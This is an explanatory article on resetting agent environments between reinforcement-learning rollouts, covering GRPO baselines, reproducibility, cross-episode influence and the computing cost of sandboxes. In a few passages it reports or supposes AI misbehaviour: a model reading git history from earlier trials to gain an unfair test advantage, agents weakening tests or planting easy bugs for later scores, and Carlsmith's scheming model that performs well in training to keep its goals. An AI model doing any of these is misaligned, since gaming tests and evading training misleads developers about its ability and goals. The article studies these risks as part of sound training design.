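# Resetting the environment for every rollout: what it costs and how well it prepares AI agents for deployment

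## What a reset does in training

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files, fill in web forms or send messages. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make behaviour like that in the better attempts more likely. Before each attempt, developers usually reset the environment in which the agent acts, which means returning it to a chosen starting state and removing the effects of earlier attempts.

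Deployed agents rarely get a reset. A careless edit from last week is still in the company's codebase, and a customer who received the wrong refund remembers it. Whether training with resets prepares an agent for such settings, and whether the resets are worth the resources they take, depends on what they do for training.

The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action, based on what it has seen. In a language-model agent, the policy is the model itself, and its weights are the numbers that training changes. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, recorded so that the trainer can score it and learn from it. The score is the reward, and each change to the weights is an update. The starting-state distribution, written ρ, is the range of situations from which attempts begin. For a coding agent, ρ might be a few thousand repositories, each with a reported bug. An episode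 is the interaction between one reset and the next, so when every rollout starts with a reset, each rollout is one episode. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) points out that the standard mathematics assumes the trainer can draw a new starting state from ρ at will, thousands or millions of times. This takes a line of code in a simulator, but with a physical robot, a person may have to put objects back by hand.

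*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coding rollout runs at Amazon. Each task consists of a written issue, a repository at a fixed commit (a saved version of the code), an image (a template of the software environment) and a set of tests. The trainer creates a sandbox (an isolated container) from the image, and the agent runs commands and edits files there over many turns. When the agent stops, the trainer extracts a patch (the difference between the agent's files and the original commit) and applies it in a second sandbox made from the same image. The tests run there, and their outcome becomes the reward. The trainer then releases both sandboxes. Nothing resets within a rollout. In the sandbox platform that *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes, file edits, installed packages and running services persist from one command to the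 next until the sandbox stops.

Suppose a trainer wants eight attempts at fixing the same bug. It can give each attempt a fresh copy of the repository, or it can run the attempts one after another in a single copy, so that each starts with whatever the last one left. Comparing these two arrangements shows most of what a reset does.

### What returns to the start and what does not

"Starting over" can refer to the environment, the agent's stored memory, outside services and people, or the model's weights. A trainer can reset some of these and not others.

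The environment includes more than the files in the repository. *Belayer* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for recovering from crashes during agent training, represents the state of a rollout after action k as P_k = (L_k, F_k, R_k), where L is the text in the model's context, F is the sandbox's file system and R is its running processes. Git, the usual tool for tracking versions of code, captures only part of F and none of R, so it misses untracked files, installed packages and long-lived processes. Running git's reset command between attempts in the shared copy would undo the edits to tracked code, but a library that attempt 2 upgraded, or a server it left running, could still be there for attempt 3.

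Stored memory covers notes, logs or databases that an agent writes for later use. In *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), up to nine copies of one model work on a task together and file plans and research notes in a shared archive. Copies can share notes this way within a rollout even if everything is reset between rollouts. But if a trainer kept such an archive from one rollout to the next, a fresh sandbox would be only a partial reset, because attempt 5 would start with the original bug and the notes from four earlier attempts.

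Effects on outside services and people are harder to reset, because deleting the sandbox doesn't undo a published package, a sent email or a colleague's annoyance. Zhou and colleagues restrict their recovery guarantee to sandboxes that block writes to the outside, and exclude any set-up with writable remote services. Training environments therefore often replace the outside world with imitations.

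The weights always carry over between attempts, since the purpose of training is to change them. Training on attempts 1 to 8 may therefore have changed the model by attempt 9. "Reset" on its own usually means resetting only the environment.

### Comparable attempts

Much current agent training depends on identical starts because of the way it decides which attempts were good. A raw reward says little. A pass on a trivial bug is no achievement, and a failure on a very hard one is no disgrace. The trainer needs a baseline, an estimate of how well the current policy does on this task from this starting point. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model to supply the estimate. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the second model, often about as large as the first, and uses the average reward of several attempts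 at the same question instead. With G attempts and rewards r_1 to r_G, attempt i receives the score

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

This quantity is called the advantage. The update makes a rollout's actions more likely if the rollout's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

If three of the attempts in the eight fresh copies fix the bug (reward 1) and five fail (reward 0), the mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375. Each success is 0.625 above the mean and each failure is 0.375 below it. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.48, gives an advantage of roughly +1.29 for each success and −0.77 for each failure. If all eight had passed or all eight had failed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the bug. Eight is a realistic group size. *PIVOT* (2026), a paper on agents that work from images, forms groups of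 exactly eight rollouts of the same task and discards incomplete ones. This left 720 of 1,680 rollouts in a navigation environment unused.

Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive why the procedure works. The group's mean reward estimates the value of the shared initial state, which is the reward the policy can expect from there. If the attempts begin in different states, the mean no longer estimates the value of any one state, and an attempt can beat the average just by starting in an easier one.

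Suppose all eight attempts use the shared copy, attempts 1 and 2 fail, and attempt 3 fixes the bug. Attempts 4 to 8 then start with the tests already passing. Because the trainer compares each attempt's files with the original commit, the patch it extracts from attempt 4 contains attempt 3's fix even if attempt 4 changed nothing. The rewards are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, with a mean of 0.75. Before division by the standard deviation, each pass gets +0.25 and each failure −0.75. Five sixths of the positive credit goes to attempts that did no work, and the policy learns to look around and declare the task finished. If attempt 1 instead breaks the build and no later attempt repairs it, all eight rewards are zero and provide no training signal, even for a bug that the same policy would have fixed in three of eight fresh copies.

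Something close to the first case has happened in testing. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that the company's model Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the git history from earlier trials.

Starting every attempt from the same state does not keep the attempts comparable at later steps. *Branching Policy Optimization* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that GRPO's baseline removes only the variation in reward that comes from the initial state. One bad command early in a fifty-step rollout can still decide the outcome, and GRPO then penalizes every action in that rollout equally. The paper's method saves the sandbox at intermediate points and starts several continuations from each, which requires restoring states more often.

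The need for identical starting states depends on the learning method. PPO uses a second model that can, in principle, estimate the value of a state that occurs only once, so it has less need for eight identical copies. GRPO saves the memory and computing that the second model would take, but it requires identical starts. This is a good tradeoff when the environment is a sandbox that is easy to copy, but not when the starting state includes a real customer.

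### Reproducible results

Resets also let developers repeat a measurement. If a model's success rate rises from one week to the next, they want to know whether the model improved or the test machine had leftovers from earlier runs that made the tasks easier. Anthropic recommends starting every trial from a clean environment, because leftover files, cached data or exhausted resources can make several trials fail together for reasons unrelated to the agent.

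Anthropic calculates that an agent that passes a task 75% of the time will pass three trials in a row about 42% of the time (0.75³). This assumes the trials are independent. These correlated failures in the shared copy violate that assumption, so eight runs there may provide little more information than one.

Repeatability takes more than restoring the files. Yan and colleagues ran the reference solutions to 500 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software bugs, under different execution conditions. Fifteen of the unchanged solutions received different verdicts depending on the conditions, 11 of them when the sandbox blocked outgoing network traffic. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points between the most and least generous allotments of computing resources on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line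 work. Competing models on leaderboards are often separated by less. Yan and colleagues therefore check settings such as processor limits, memory, time zone and network access before grading. They also confirm that each task's reference solution passes and an empty patch fails, a check that turned up two tasks where the empty patch passed.

Even a perfect reset controls only the starting state of an attempt. Work by He and colleagues assumes that a restored snapshot has the same probabilities of what happens next, so network replies and random seeds can still vary. The model also samples its words at random. Repeatability here means a stable success rate over many attempts, and eight attempts from fresh copies of the environment will still produce a mixture of passes and failures.

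### No reward from arranging later tasks

In the shared copy, whatever attempt 2 leaves behind becomes part of attempt 3's task. An agent could therefore raise its later scores without getting better at fixing bugs, by leaving the solution in a comment, weakening a test, or planting an easy bug for a later attempt to find. These are all examples of cross-episode influence, in which behaviour in one episode changes the situations or rewards of later ones. With eight fresh copies, none of these tactics would raise later scores, because each attempt's changes are deleted with its sandbox.

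Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish an absent incentive from a hidden one, which is present although the learner behaves as if it were not. They found in experiments that changing the learning algorithm can make the learner act on a hidden incentive. A complete reset gives stronger assurance because it removes the incentive, at least for influence through the environment, whichever algorithm the trainer uses.

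In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of episode. The "intuitive" episode is the unit a developer finds natural and rewards at its end. The "incentivized" episode is the span of time whose consequences affect how training changes the model. Resets are one reason developers assume that the two match. Carlsmith imagines an agent that each day can either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. Even if a developer calls each day an episode, training may reward the gift, depending on the details of the algorithm. If a reset prevents the gift from reaching the next day, the agent cannot make the trade.

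An agent's actions can still influence later episodes after its sandbox is deleted, through stored memory, outside services, the schedule of tasks, or the model's weights. Many trainers pick the next tasks automatically, and if they base the choice on past scores, an agent's failures affect which tasks it gets later. Carlsmith's main concern involves the weights: a model might perform well in training so that the updates leave its goals intact, and resetting the environment doesn't prevent this. A model could also develop a goal that extends beyond the episode even if training gives it no incentive to do so. For example, a model rewarded for collecting gold coins within ten minutes might come to want gold coins for all time, because both goals would earn the same reward in training.

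### How often to reset, and how to judge the agent

Resetting is a matter of degree, and Sharma and colleagues capture the degree in one formula:

p̃(·|s,a) = (1 − ε) p(·|s,a) + ε ρ(·)

Here p(·|s,a) gives the probabilities of the next state when the agent takes action a in state s. The next state comes from p with probability 1 − ε. With probability ε, the environment resets and the next state is a starting state drawn from ρ. Resets occur every 1/ε steps on average. At ε = 0, the environment never resets after the first start, so the agent has to live with the results of its actions permanently. When ε is close to 0, resets are rare and most mistakes last a long time. When ε is large, most consequences disappear within a few actions, and at ε = 1 the agent's actions have no effect on what it sees next.

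Sharma and colleagues say that environments are usually reset every 100 to 1,000 steps, which means the chance of a reset at each step, ε, is between 0.01 and 0.001. For a robot that a person attends to every few hours or days, they suggest 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps between resets. The chance that no reset occurs within n steps is (1 − ε)^n, so an action's effects have about a 37% chance of going 1,000 steps without a reset at ε = 0.001, and about a 0.004% chance at ε = 0.01. Real coding rollouts end when the agent submits or runs out of time, not at random, so the formula describes how often resets happen but not their exact timing. A rollout of fifty commands corresponds to an ε of about 0.02.

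What counts as a good value of ε depends on what the developer wants from the agent, and Sharma and colleagues define two standards. Deployed policy evaluation takes the policy at a given moment in training, starts it afresh from ρ, and measures the reward it can expect:

J_D(π) = E[ Σ γ^j r(s_j, a_j) ],

where r is the reward at step j and γ, a number below 1, gives later rewards less weight. A learning method does well by this standard if its policy approaches the best possible one quickly. Rewards earned or lost while practising do not count. Continuing policy evaluation counts nothing else:

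C = lim (h→∞) (1/h) E[ Σ r(s_t, a_t) ], summed from t = 0 to h.

Lifetime reward is the average reward per step over the agent's whole life, including every mistake it made while learning. The lecture slides of Stanford's *RL for Robots* use a robot chef as an example of an agent to judge by its final policy, and a Mars rover as an example of one to judge by its lifetime reward.

The two standards can conflict over the same behaviour. Suppose attempt 3, working in the shared copy, fixes the bug and adds a test and a clear note, so that nobody has to work on the problem again. A trainer comparing eight attempts would call this contamination, but a team that keeps one codebase for years would call it good engineering, and an agent trained only on fresh copies is never rewarded for it. Resets make attempts comparable and results reproducible, and they stop one episode from influencing another,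 but these benefits may not all justify a reset in the same place.

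## The computing cost of a new environment for every rollout

Resetting the environment for every rollout takes computing time because the trainer has to build a new sandbox before the agent can begin, and usually builds another to grade the result. For coding agents, this is normally a small expense compared with running the model, although it grows when images load slowly or many sandboxes start at once. Developers spend far more on keeping sandboxes open during a rollout than on resetting them, but they would also have to keep them open with a persistent environment.

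### The life of one sandbox

For each of the eight attempts at the bug, the trainer requests a sandbox from a cluster, a group of networked machines that share work. Scheduling software picks a machine with room, and that machine downloads the task's image if it has no copy, prepares a file system and starts the container. The download is often the slowest step. In Yan and colleagues' records for images of 1.3 to 8.4 GB, creation took a median of 17.4 seconds with a download and 4.1 seconds without one. Jobs that need graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train and run models) start more slowly. *Firepool* (2026) reports that such jobs on LinkedIn's clusters took 22 to 35 seconds to start when a 12.2 GB image was already on the machine, and averaged 1.3 to 7.5 minutes when the image had to cross the network.

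Preparing an environment takes work even without a download or a container. In the lighter, container-free set-up that *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) describes, copying the repository and its Python environment from a local cache takes nearly half of the preparation time.

Next, the program that will run the agent's commands must start, the network rules must be in place, and the sandbox must pass a health check. The agent can then begin work. Each action involves sending a command to the sandbox, running it and returning the output. Yan and colleagues measured the delay this adds by sending commands that do nothing through three sandbox systems. The medians were 2.0, 14.3 and 203.5 milliseconds, so over 150 commands the slowest system adds 30 seconds more than the fastest. *Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a sandbox system from Microsoft, reports larger gaps from a different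 test. Microsoft's system averaged 0.28 seconds per command and the commercial service Modal averaged 2.05 seconds, or 42 seconds against about five minutes over 150 commands.

*Dockerless* (2026) compares three ways of scoring a finished rollout, one of which runs the task's tests, and finds that they add 41 to 180 seconds to rollouts that average 2,308 seconds.

Failure to dispose of sandboxes can waste a lot of computing resources. If a trainer stops waiting for a slow request, the cluster may still create the sandbox, and then nothing uses or deletes it. In one stress test, Yan and colleagues counted at least 4,181 more live sandboxes than agents to use them.

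### Why the length of a rollout matters

Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026), in *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for the delay that the sandbox system adds to a rollout:

tax = (T_create + T_ready) + Σ T_action,i + T_orchestration, with the sum running from i = 1 to S.

T_create is the time to set up the environment, and T_ready is the further wait until the first command can run. T_action,i is the time the system spends on action i, and S is the number of actions. T_orchestration is the time taken by the software that coordinates the sandboxes. The formula excludes the time spent generating the model's actions and computing the reward.

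A rollout incurs the start-up terms once and the action term S times. Suppose that start-up takes 10 seconds, each action takes 0.2 seconds, and orchestration takes no time:

| Actions in the rollout | Start-up | All actions | Total | Start-up's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 s | 2 s | 12 s | 83% |
| 50 | 10 s | 10 s | 20 s | 50% |
| 150 | 10 s | 30 s | 40 s | 25% |

Halving the start-up time saves 5 seconds in every row, which is 42% of the shortest rollout but 12.5% of the longest. Halving the time per action saves 1 second in the shortest rollout and 15 seconds in the longest. A developer training agents on quick lookups therefore gains more from faster starts, while one training them on long repairs gains more from faster commands.

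Small delays add up over a training run. Graviet and colleagues measure them in worker-hours, each an hour of one machine slot that runs a sandbox. Over a million rollouts, one extra second per rollout adds 278 worker-hours, and an extra tenth of a second per action adds 4,167 if each rollout has 150 actions.

### Comparing four kinds of host

Graviet and colleagues ran the same fixed sequences of commands on four kinds of host: a single container, a commercial hosted sandbox, containers under Kubernetes (software that runs containers across many machines), and a cloud virtual machine, which simulates a whole computer with its own operating system. They repeated each test 100 times. The workloads ranged from a minimal command to copying a real repository from the network, inspecting the code, applying a patch and running the tests.

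The cold start, meaning the time from requesting a new environment to running a command in it, varied by a factor of up to 110 across hosts. The hosted sandbox had the fastest median and the virtual machine the slowest. On the heaviest workload, the virtual machine took only about 1.9 times as long as the hosted sandbox, because both had to do much the same additional work. For example, if one host starts in 0.2 seconds and another in 22, adding 24 seconds of identical work to each reduces the ratio from 110 to 1.9.

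For rollouts of 150 steps, the slowest host took 42.5 seconds and the fastest took 23.4. With N rollouts of L seconds each, the total is N × L / 3,600 worker-hours. For a million rollouts, Graviet and colleagues get 11,811 worker-hours on the slowest host and 6,495 on the fastest, a difference of 5,316. (The rounded times give 5,306, so the authors presumably used unrounded ones.)

The 5,316 extra hours of computing are cheap, at about $1,015 in total, or a tenth of a cent per rollout. This estimate uses a September 2026 list price of $3.055 an hour for an Amazon machine with 32 virtual processors and 128 GB of memory, as quoted in *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The machine could fit sixteen workers with two processors and 8 GB each, so each worker-hour would cost about $0.19. At the rates of Runloop, the most expensive hosted service the paper lists, the same hours would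 cost about $2,200.

All five authors of the infrastructure study work for Daytona, which sells hosted sandboxes, the kind that started fastest in their tests. Yan and colleagues, who were testing their own system against others, also found large differences in start-up time. A system that restores saved virtual machines started a single sandbox in 0.08 seconds, while three systems based on Kubernetes took 1.45 to 2.46 seconds. But the start-up time of one sandbox is a poor guide to how a system will handle thousands. When 10,000 requests arrived together, the restoring system delivered only 7,740 working sandboxes. Amazon's own system delivered all 10,000 in 308 seconds, although its developers had spent more effort tuning it than the others.

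### Starting thousands of sandboxes at once

Huang and colleagues report that a single training job can request up to 32,000 sandboxes on DSec, DeepSeek's sandbox platform. They also report that DSec runs in several large units, one of which has nearly 160 machines and 30,000 processor cores. That unit serves about 3 million sandboxes a day, with up to about 380,000 open at once. Three million a day averages about 35 per second, but the peak rate exceeds 5,000 per second, so DeepSeek has to build for bursts more than 100 times the average.

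Creating many sandboxes at once makes each one start more slowly. When Peng and colleagues created 1,000 in parallel, each took 11.75 seconds on average, even though every machine already had the images. *RollArt* (2025) reports that a reset can take hundreds of seconds in production when many machines download images together and saturate the network. When environments time out, the average time rises to 513 seconds and the reset accounts for 78% of the rollout.

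Machines have to download images because there are too many to store on every machine. In one week, DSec's container tasks used 11,266 base images and 102,171 workspaces, each containing a task's repository and the packages it needs. Together with the files for virtual machines, they took up more than 130 terabytes. Within one job, the median container image was used for only three sandboxes, so a machine that keeps a copy will rarely reuse it soon.

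DeepSeek instead loads image data on demand. In a sample of its container images, running sandboxes read only 4.2% to 13.3% of the data. A container starts after fetching an index of its files, then fetches each file's contents when a program first opens it. Huang and colleagues tested this with 8,192 containers on ten machines. The workload finished in about 35 minutes, as fast as when every machine already had the images on its disk. With full downloads it took over 60 minutes, 1.71 times as long. On-demand loading also cut disk writes by 57%.

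*LEGO-RL* (2026) reports a similar gain on 100 images from SWE-bench Verified. On-demand loading cut the median start time from 2.66 to 1.57 seconds and network traffic from 21.6 GB to 1.59 GB. The slowest start was 23 times faster, which matters because a trainer that compares eight attempts has to wait for the last one to finish.

DeepSeek also saved time by changing how it supplies the repository and tools to each sandbox. When it unpacked them from an archive into every sandbox, one workload took 79 minutes. The workload took 45 minutes when the sandboxes shared a read-only layer containing these files and each wrote its changes to a private layer on top. Each agent still sees a fresh copy of the files without the machine having to make one.

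Memory limits how many sandboxes fit on a machine. About 90% of DSec's sandboxes use no more than 5% of the processor capacity they request, so DeepSeek can run as many as 3,200 containers on one machine and have them share its processors. Memory is harder to share, because files and running programs stay there between commands. DSec's small virtual machines used to keep separate copies of identical image data. Letting them share one copy reduced peak memory use by 40.2% in a test, although peak processor use rose from 26.5% to 41.4%. Separately, returning unused memory to the host cut memory use over time by 21.2%.

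### Sandbox costs next to GPU costs

Yan and colleagues estimate that sandboxes cost 1.7% to 4.0% as much as the GPUs in three sets of production training runs at Amazon. At list prices, eight Nvidia B200 GPUs cost $160.65 an hour, or about $20 each. A sandbox with two processors and 8 GB of memory costs about $0.10 an hour if they divide the machine's price by processors, or $0.20 if they divide it by memory. The runs used 3.3 to 3.75 sandbox-hours for every GPU-hour, so each $20 of GPU time required $0.33 to $0.74 of sandbox time. Adding an allowance for repeated tests and evaluations gives the range of 1.7% to 4.0%.

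The share can be much higher. Liu and colleagues trained a small 4-billion-parameter model for 70 hours on one machine with eight B200 GPUs and allowed up to 252 sandboxes at once. They ran the sandboxes on the machine's spare processors, at almost no extra rental cost. They calculate that renting capacity for 252 sandboxes throughout would have cost between $1,709 on a shared pool of Amazon machines and $14,718 at Runloop's list price. At the GPU price that Yan and colleagues used, the eight GPUs would cost about $11,200 for the same period. Renting sandboxes separately would therefore have added between 15% and 131% to the GPU bill.

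Much of the difference between the two estimates comes from the number of sandboxes per GPU, which is about 3.5 in Amazon's runs and up to 31.5 in the other estimate. Liu and colleagues' hosted prices also assume that each sandbox reserves four processors and 16 GB for the whole run, but some services charge less for paused sandboxes. Prices vary by supplier too. Peng and colleagues priced 128 sandboxes for 240 hours at $10,305 on Modal and $3,362 on their own system. Their system would cost $673 on spot machines, which are cheaper because the cloud company can take them back. Liu and colleagues' comparison leaves out the time engineers spend running a self-hosted system.

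Resets cause little of the time that trainers spend waiting for rollouts, though any GPU time they waste could add a cost that the sandbox bill leaves out. At Yan and colleagues' prices, one idle minute on eight B200s costs $2.68, as much as 14 sandbox-hours at $0.19. Waiting for rollouts took 40.8% and 66.1% of training time in the two cases that *LEGO-RL* reports, and 65% to 78% of the time per update in Amazon's runs. Yan and colleagues traced 3,734 updates and found that obtaining sandboxes for the agents took at most 0.9% of the time. Obtaining fresh sandboxes for grading took another 4.5% to 6.8%. Running the tests took 8% to 11%, or 38% when each patch went through two sets of tests.

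Keeping spare sandboxes ready shortens the wait but costs money. In three pairs of Amazon training runs, ready-made grading sandboxes cut the median wait from 6.2 seconds to 0.12 seconds, but multiplied the reserved processor time by 2.46 because many spares sat unused. The extra reservation was about 400 processor-hours per run, or roughly $20 to $40 at Yan and colleagues' prices. Each run used 16 GPUs, which together cost about $321 an hour, so the spares would pay for themselves if they shortened the run by four to seven minutes. After the first update, the runs with spares were on average 8.7 seconds faster per update, or a little over three minutes in all. But the 95% confidence interval ranges from 38.4 seconds faster to 21.0 seconds slower per update, so it is unclear whether the spares were worth the money.

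Sandboxes can take a far larger share of the cost when developers run agents without training them. *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost of running three OpenAI models on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 4.0. Processors and memory for the sandboxes made up 16.4% of the total for GPT-6 Sol, 33.5% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 74.2% for GPT-6 Luna. Luna's share is so high largely because the list price of its tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) is one twentieth of GPT-6 Sol's.

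These percentages do not apply to training, where the developer pays for GPUs to update the model as well as to run it. Amazon's 1.7–4.0% is a better guide there. But Li and colleagues describe a fall in the price of running models that could affect training too. They compared October 2026 list prices for models that score at least 50% on an earlier version of the test. The cheapest such model released in November 2025 costs $4.50 per million tokens, and the cheapest released in July 2026 costs $0.11, while Amazon's container prices stayed roughly flat. If the cost of running a model fell tenfold and nothing else changed, a sandbox share of 16.4% would rise to about 66%.

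### Which costs would a persistent environment avoid?

The sandbox bill covers resetting, isolation and holding. Resetting means creating and deleting sandboxes. Isolation means keeping an agent's code away from other agents, the host machine and the internet. Holding means keeping the agent's files and running programs available while the model generates its next action.

The table below gives rough prices for these over a million rollouts, again at $0.19 an hour for a sandbox with two processors and 8 GB. It combines measurements from different companies, so only the orders of magnitude are meaningful.

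| Time per rollout | Source of the time | Sandbox-hours per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 s, creation with the image already present | Yan and colleagues | 1,140 | $220 |
| 17.4 s, creation with a download | Yan and colleagues | 4,830 | $920 |
| 19.1 s, gap between slowest and fastest host | Graviet and colleagues | 5,316 | $1,015 |
| 17.4 min, median life of a container | Huang and colleagues | 290,000 | $55,400 |

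Even with a download, creation takes less than 2% of a typical container's lifetime. A second sandbox for grading would roughly double the creation cost, but it would still be small. Sandboxes spend most of the remaining time waiting for the model, which took up 74% to 91% of their lifetimes in Yan and colleagues' traces. DeepSeek's costs are lower than the last row suggests because its sandboxes share processors and memory instead of reserving them.

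A persistent environment would avoid most of the computing needed for resets. If an agent worked through 1,000 tasks in one environment, the system would create that environment once instead of 1,000 times, with no repeated downloads. This would save a lot in the conditions that *RollArt* describes, where resets take up most of the rollout. It would save much less on a system that already loads images on demand.

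Persistent environments would still need isolation. Some of the overhead of isolation occurs at each start, so fewer starts would reduce it. Amazon's network rules, for example, raised the median creation time from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds. Other overhead, such as the extra memory a virtual machine needs, lasts as long as the environment runs. DeepSeek has seen agents crash the operating system underneath their sandboxes, and a persistent environment has no scheduled reset to clear such damage.

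Holding an environment's state would take at least as many computing resources without resets, because the environment has to keep its state between tasks as well as while the model generates text. Better scheduling can reduce the resources needed with or without resets. Li and colleagues, for instance, built a system that delays a command until the machine has enough free capacity, and moves the memory of waiting sandboxes to disk when space runs short. It completed 3.8 to 10 times as many commands per hour as a system that reserves each sandbox's full allocation, with similar command times.

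Careless sharing of machines between sandboxes can defeat some of the purpose of resets. Li and colleagues tested this on AlgoTune, where agents earn a higher score for making programs run faster. When they scored identical final programs on machines that admitted too many sandboxes, activity in other sandboxes distorted the measured running times. Scores were 77% higher on average than under full reservation, with a standard deviation of 278%. With their own scheduler, the average change was −4%.

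A persistent environment also limits how much work can run in parallel. Eight attempts in eight fresh copies can finish in about 17 minutes if each takes the median time. They would take 2 hours and 19 minutes in one shared copy, where they would have to run one after another. To keep its GPUs busy, a trainer would need many persistent environments running in parallel, and would have to pay for keeping the state of each one for as long as it existed.

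## Reusing and sharing environments, and what is left behind

A coding agent changes very little of its sandbox at each step. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du et al., 2026) found that an average step altered about 0.005% of the file data and 12.2% of the memory of running processes. Building a whole new sandbox to undo such small changes looks wasteful. Developers can give an agent a clean start with less work by preparing sandboxes in advance, cleaning used ones, letting several agents share one running program, or saving a state and returning to it. Each method restores a different part of the environment, and anything it fails to restore can distort the rewards.

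### Preparing sandboxes in advance

Amazon's sandbox service, Sandman, created 3.13 million sandboxes for 122 training runs between 3 and 17 October 2026, or about 26,000 per run. Yan and colleagues found that demand was uneven. In one group of runs, Sandman created 1.8 sandboxes a second on average, but requests reached 132 in one second when two runs started together. Demand was also repetitive, with each run using only 24 to 88 images. In one run, about 80% of requests for the same image came less than ten seconds apart.

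This pattern makes it attractive to prewarm sandboxes, which means starting them before they are requested. A prewarmed sandbox is as clean as one built on demand, because no agent has used it. But it reserves its full share of processors and memory while it waits, and only rollouts that need the same image can use it. Sandboxes already spend most of their time waiting for the model, and prewarming adds another idle period before the agent starts.

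In the three pairs of Amazon runs described earlier, spare grading sandboxes prepared in advance handled 93% to 96% of gradings and more than doubled the reserved processor time, but did not reliably speed up training. The runs with spares reached their 24th update 9.4% sooner, but in two of the three pairs, most of the lead came from a first update that finished about 400 seconds early, far more than the spares could have saved. With only three pairs, the comparison could not have detected a change smaller than about 39 seconds per update, or 24%, so a modest speed-up remains possible.

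Yan and colleagues also replayed the recorded demand after cutting the time an unrequested spare could wait from 35 minutes to 5. This roughly halved the idle time, and spares still met at least 94.5% of requests. Even so, Amazon now creates sandboxes on demand by default and leaves prewarming as an option.

### Cleaning a used sandbox

Cleaning is harder than prewarming because someone has to decide which changes to undo. Git can restore tracked files and delete untracked ones, but it doesn't remove installed packages, stop running programs or reset settings such as the time zone.

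When Sandman creates a grading sandbox for reuse, it therefore records a wider baseline: the repository and its git settings, the installed packages, selected system and home files, environment variables, the time zone and the running processes. After each grading, it restores whatever has changed, or deletes the sandbox if it can't. It reuses a sandbox at most eight times, and retires it early if a verdict contradicts an earlier one on the same patch and tests. Sandman reuses only grading sandboxes, so each agent still works in a sandbox that no other agent has used.

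Yan and colleagues tested the method by mixing real patches with planted leftovers, and ran 787 gradings under each arrangement. A plain reset gave 64 wrong results, including all 60 gradings that followed planted contamination, while the baseline check gave none. In ordinary training work, Amazon repeated 3,646 gradings from reused sandboxes in fresh ones, and 3,642 agreed. None of those tasks was known to be sensitive to reuse, so the agreement doesn't show that the check was necessary there.

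The check also covers only what its designers thought to record, and it normally skips deeply nested package files and shared memory. An early version missed edits to files that were already modified in the image, and a bug in another version deleted the task's repository during the reset. If the baseline itself is defective, the check restores the defect. Sandman reused one sandbox three times although it had been faulty from the start, which produced four incorrect scores of zero.

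Reusing sandboxes meant creating fewer of them, but it did not save sandbox time. On SWE-bench Verified, only 8 of 64,199 checks required a fresh sandbox. On SWE-Gym, another collection of repository tasks, 23.7% did, mostly because the tests had rebuilt files. Compared with using each prewarmed sandbox once, reuse cut the number of sandboxes created per grading by 29%. But cleaned sandboxes then sat idle until a matching task arrived. When Yan and colleagues replayed eight recorded workloads, building a new sandbox for each grading, which is also the cleanest method, used the least sandbox time and cost Amazon the least.

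In a larger experiment with six pairs of runs, Amazon combined reuse with stricter task screening and new access controls, and limited the pool to 32 sandboxes. About half of the gradings then had to wait for a new sandbox, with a median wait of 38.6 seconds. The resulting models succeeded in 46.1% of attempts at tasks kept out of training, compared with 48.4% for models trained the original way. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 0.43 to 4.22 percentage points. The lower success rate is another reason for caution, but because Amazon made the changes together, it is unclear whether reuse contributed.

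### Sharing one running program

Websites and desktop applications take longer to start than a simple command line, so agents that operate them have more to gain from sharing. Yan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Sandbox*, start an application once and let several agents use it at the same time, each with private data. The system treats three sorts of data differently:

- For databases and user files, it stores each agent's changes separately on top of a common original.
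- For caches and search indexes, it keeps private copies or rebuilds them.
- For temporary resources such as a display, it creates new ones when an agent's environment becomes active.

A reset gives the agent a clean set of private data and leaves the program running. In an online shop, for instance, it erases the agent's orders and account changes but keeps the server up.

Yan, Jiao and colleagues compared this with ordinary Docker containers, with eight environments running at once. The number of environments completed per second rose 2.2-fold on WebArena, a test on copies of websites, 3.1-fold on OSWorld, a test of desktop work, and 6.2-fold on VisualWebArena, a web test that also requires understanding images. On VisualWebArena, memory per environment also fell by a factor of 9.2, and added storage fell by a factor of 504. Resets improved by as little as 3% or as much as 7.3-fold, depending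 on the application.

Four models, tested without further training, also each scored higher on all three tests when run on the shared system, by 0.4 to 10 percentage points. A faithful substitute should produce about the same scores as the original, so such a consistent increase is slightly worrying. Faster responses or fewer timeouts might explain it, but so might a difference in what the agents could see or change.

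The training results are more reassuring because the final models were tested on the same system. After supervised training and reinforcement learning, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on the shared system scored 13.05% on WebArena, compared with 12.93% for one trained in Docker. Both scored 27.03% on VisualWebArena. On OSWorld, the model trained on the shared system scored 26.04% and the one trained in Docker scored 25.48%.

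Sharing is safe only if no agent can write to anything that another agent reads. *CUA-Sandbox* expresses the requirement as

W_i ∩ W_j = ∅ for i ≠ j,

where W_i is everything that agent i can change. The two sets must have nothing in common. If the designers of the shop overlooked its search index, one agent could rename a product and another agent would find the new name in its search results.

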